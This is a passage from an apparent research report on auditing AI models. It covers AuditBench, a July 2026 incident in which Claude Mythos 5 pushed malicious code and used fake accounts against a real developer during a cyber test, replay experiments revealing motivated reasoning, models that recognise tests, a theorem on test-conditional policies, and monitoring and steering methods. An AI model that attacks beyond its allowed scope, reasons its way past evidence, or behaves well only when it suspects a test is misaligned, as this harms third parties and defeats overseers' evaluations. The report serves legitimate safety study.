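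Repeating the search helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the chance of success depends heavily on the behaviour. If every investigation by chat had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, 16 of them would all fail only about once in 1,100 times. But investigations by chat found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the scepticism about regulation in one of 16. If the chance of finding a behaviour is one in 16 per run, another 16 runs would all miss it 36 per cent of the time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits largely failed to detect a behaviour limited to narrow circumstances.

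This problem remains with white-box tools. A sparse autoencoder can reveal only the features it has learned. AuditBench applied the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle to the target on 50 general prompts, which might not trigger a narrow behaviour. The two steering tools used the investigator's own messages, so they depended on the investigator raising the right subject. A proof like those for the ACAS Xu networks would first need a mathematical definition of the behaviour.

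Kane and colleagues propose a test that lies between questioning a model and reading its activations. The auditor trains a small part of the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that does not.

The auditor tried this method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The auditor attached a small set of trainable weights to the model. For false claims about running code, training 5 per cent of these weights produced 64 per cent of the effect of training all of them. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered the false claims, but none that triggered the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished the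 seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model.

The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour or see the activations. A developer could offer the test through a service that trains the model on request and keeps the weights private. But the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

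## Models that recognise tests: the UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well several models could break into computer networks when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, acted against a real software developer who had no part in the test. Nobody had implanted this behaviour, whereas the researchers who built AuditBench had implanted every behaviour that its auditors looked for.

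The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

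The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The technical report that Willison (2026) quotes puts the start of the activity three days earlier. In 122 attempts at two exercises, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

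In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. As in long Codex sessions, a summary replaced the earlier conversation, but this one was entirely plain text, so they could edit it. They replaced wording that called real people simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some only suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, while others stated this outright or made clear that the model was on the live internet.

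The researchers used each edited summary both to have Mythos 5 resume the task for up to 50 turns and to ask it direct questions about the maintainer. When it resumed the task, a simulator produced realistic responses to its commands, so nothing it did reached the real internet. This was a closed-loop experiment with a simulated plant, whereas questioning took the controller out of its loop. Because the summary is part of the controller's memory, editing it also let the researchers set some of the controller's internal state directly, without searching for inputs that would produce it.

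After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. At 95 per cent confidence, this implies a true rate of at least 86 per cent. The count includes replays in which the model only prepared a further attack.

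An explicit ban had far more effect than learning that the target was real, which made no measurable difference. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack and to undo what the model had already done, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is compatible with a true rate between 3 and 31 per cent. This difference is hard to explain if the model had made an honest mistake about who the maintainer was. The three remaining attacks are harder to interpret, because developers would normally put a ban in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might give it more weight than a note in a summary.

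An assessor who only asked questions would have judged Mythos 5 and several other models much too favourably. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did this. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

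Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues checked its answers for 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90 per cent of answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent, it took the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was correct. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas random errors would have pointed in both directions.

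The answers also got worse as the attack went on. In replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely with each turn to call the maintainer simulated. An AI classifier judged that the new evidence counted against any link to the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays and supported a link in only one, so the evidence does not explain the change. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, but they lacked the information about the training process to check.

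The replays are limited evidence of real conduct. They were simulations, although Mythos 5 considered in only 9 per cent of them whether the responses to its commands were simulated. They also covered only one kind of task. The researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation that produced its actions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber exercises. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left them connected. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that the internet they could reach was a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it had inferred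 too much about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The worst of the four also involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic replayed the run with edited evidence and got much the same result as AISI. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic also showed individual results of the model's commands to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the original model's interpretation depended on more than those results.

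Replays of the other incidents pointed to different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often. An internal research model had stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns of the episode. A language model's actions vary from run to run, so one good outcome is weak evidence about its policy.

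Anthropic also examined the models' activations. For Mythos 5, the activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This evidence agrees with the replays but adds little to them. In these investigations, editing the model's memory and rerunning the loop gave clearer evidence than reading its activations.

### How often models suspect a test

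Mythos 5 harmed its case by treating a real person as part of a test. A model that recognises a real test creates the opposite problem, because it may behave well only during the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an agent as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about whether it is in a test. This definition does not require intent, so a model that works badly on prompts unlike those in its tests also meets it.

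Such signals are hard to remove. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its operators.

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has a cyber exercise to solve and could attack an unrelated third party. They ran each scenario between two and five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code:

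| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The reasons for the low figures differ between models. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in longer runs. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was that it would be impractical. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

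A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality, while a model that thinks somebody is assessing its conduct may attack less. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the others. Astra's 32 per cent attack rate may therefore be higher than it would be against a real target, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

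Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of cases in one of its tests.

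That figure includes cases in which the model only considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, without concluding that it was. In the October report, a run counts if the idea appears anywhere in the model's reasoning. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed one. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned a test of alignment, although some may have been guesses prompted by the question.

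If a model often suspects that it is being tested, a clean record can, in the worst case, provide almost no evidence of safety. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspected a test in 960 of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 tests are then informative. By the zero-failure rule used for driverless cars, 1,000 clean tests put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but 40 put it only below 7.5 per cent. Even the weaker bound assumes that the 40 tests resemble ordinary use.

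The institute and Anthropic disagree about how far test awareness explains the better behaviour of newer models, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes. Anthropic credits changes in training, citing its finding that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that alignment may have improved but cannot separate that from greater awareness. Results also vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's replication of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

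### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro asks what an assessor could conclude from behaviour alone if a model's policy can depend on such a signal. Write the policy as π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the conversation so far, h, and the signal, z. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The assessor observes only a finite set of conversations.
- Policies can depend on z.
- Some safe policy and some unsafe policy agree on every conversation in the test but differ elsewhere.

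No analysis of the test results can distinguish those two policies. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the assessor's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. Both policies give the same responses to the same inputs and those signals, so every transcript is equally likely under both, however often the assessor repeats the test.

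The proof is short because it relies mostly on the last assumption. Moore's theorem had already shown something similar for finite machines, but its proof uses a rather contrived machine that counts its inputs. A language model doesn't need a counter if its prompt contains signs of a test, which makes the unsafe policy more plausible.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the point with an agent that must cross a grid without touching lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One policy avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. The test results don't distinguish these policies, though a developer would want to treat a clumsy agent differently from one that behaves well only in tests.

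Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, to show that a real language model can have such a policy. After ordinary supervised training on harmless material, the model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but not when the same intention was only implicit. This shows that such policies exist and are easy to create, but not how likely a commercial model is to acquire one in normal training.

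### Making tests look like use

The difficulty shrinks as the signal weakens. Let I be the information, in nats, that the signal carries about whether the model is in a test or in real use, if the two are equally common. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I).

The guardrails carry 0.216 nats of information, which gives a limit of 0.66. The true maximum is 0.5, because the agent sees no guardrails in half of real layouts and can act differently in all of those. If a cue appears in 51 per cent of tests and 49 per cent of real conversations, the limit falls to 0.02, and it is zero if the cue carries no information.

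If test tasks are a random sample of real ones and nothing marks them out, a model that fails on one real task in 100 also fails on about one test in 100. An assessor could then conclude that a model's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent after about 3,000 tests without a failure. A backdoor that responds to a secret phrase could still escape detection, but only because the phrase would be as rare in real use as in the tests. If somebody later used the phrase more often, the estimate would no longer hold.

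Long tests are difficult to make indistinguishable from real tasks, because weak cues add up. Suppose there are 10,000 independent details that a task might contain, each of which appears in 51 per cent of tests and 49 per cent of real tasks. A test would have about 5,100 of them and a real task about 4,900, with a standard deviation of 50 in each case. A model that counted them and classified any task with more than 5,000 as a test would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

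A developer who monitors real use does not need a test that imitates it. If the developer monitors every conversation, or a random sample that the model cannot identify, the model cannot tell when it is unmonitored, and a policy that behaves badly in real use leaves a record. However, the evidence may arrive after the damage. AISI's agents were active for three days before the security team noticed, and the institute has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews.

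The monitor can also be wrong. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. An assessor should be wary of the same reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic. At that rate, a model might treat real systems as simulated in 7,600 of every million sessions. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

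### Suppressing the signal inside the model

The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, so white-box access offers another way around it. Researchers can try to remove the model's internal representation of being tested, instead of disguising the test. They compare the model's activations on prompts that look like tests with those on prompts that look like ordinary use, and take the difference as the pattern for "this is a test". They then subtract this pattern from the activations while the model takes a safety test, and measure its behaviour again. In Santos-Grueiro's notation, this holds the conversation h fixed and changes z.

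Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the change to its activations may have damaged its judgement in general. Comparing the result with the effect of random patterns of the same strength helps to separate these explanations. Suppose bad behaviour rises from 1 to 8 per cent when researchers subtract the test pattern. If a random pattern raises it to 7 per cent, recognition of the test explains very little of the increase, but if a random pattern leaves it at 1 per cent, recognition is the more likely cause.

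Steering can still have side effects even with that control. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made them report faults that they did not have. A pattern for "test" may also overlap with patterns for fiction, danger or suspicion. If steering makes a model less suspicious in general, it might be fooled in the test by a trick that it would detect in real use.

If behaviour stays the same, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern, or only one of several. Even if the model writes fewer remarks about tests, it may still recognise them, since a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour rather than behaviour specific to tests. Suppression can therefore show that a good test result depended on the model recognising the test, but it cannot yet show that the result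 did not.

### What outside assessors could see by late 2026

Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of every model they studied. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic also had access to unredacted transcripts of the incident. AISI did not have access to the training process, so it could document motivated reasoning but not trace its cause. Anthropic, which had that access, searched its training data and past models but found no single root cause.

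METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got broader access. For the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment, METR could read transcripts from beyond the period in question and talk to employees, who were free to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

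OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Assessors on such terms may be able to see which tests a developer ran and how it trained the model, which they could not reliably learn from the model's answers. How much they can establish will depend on the scope, since an assessor with the weights but no training records would face the same gap as AISI.
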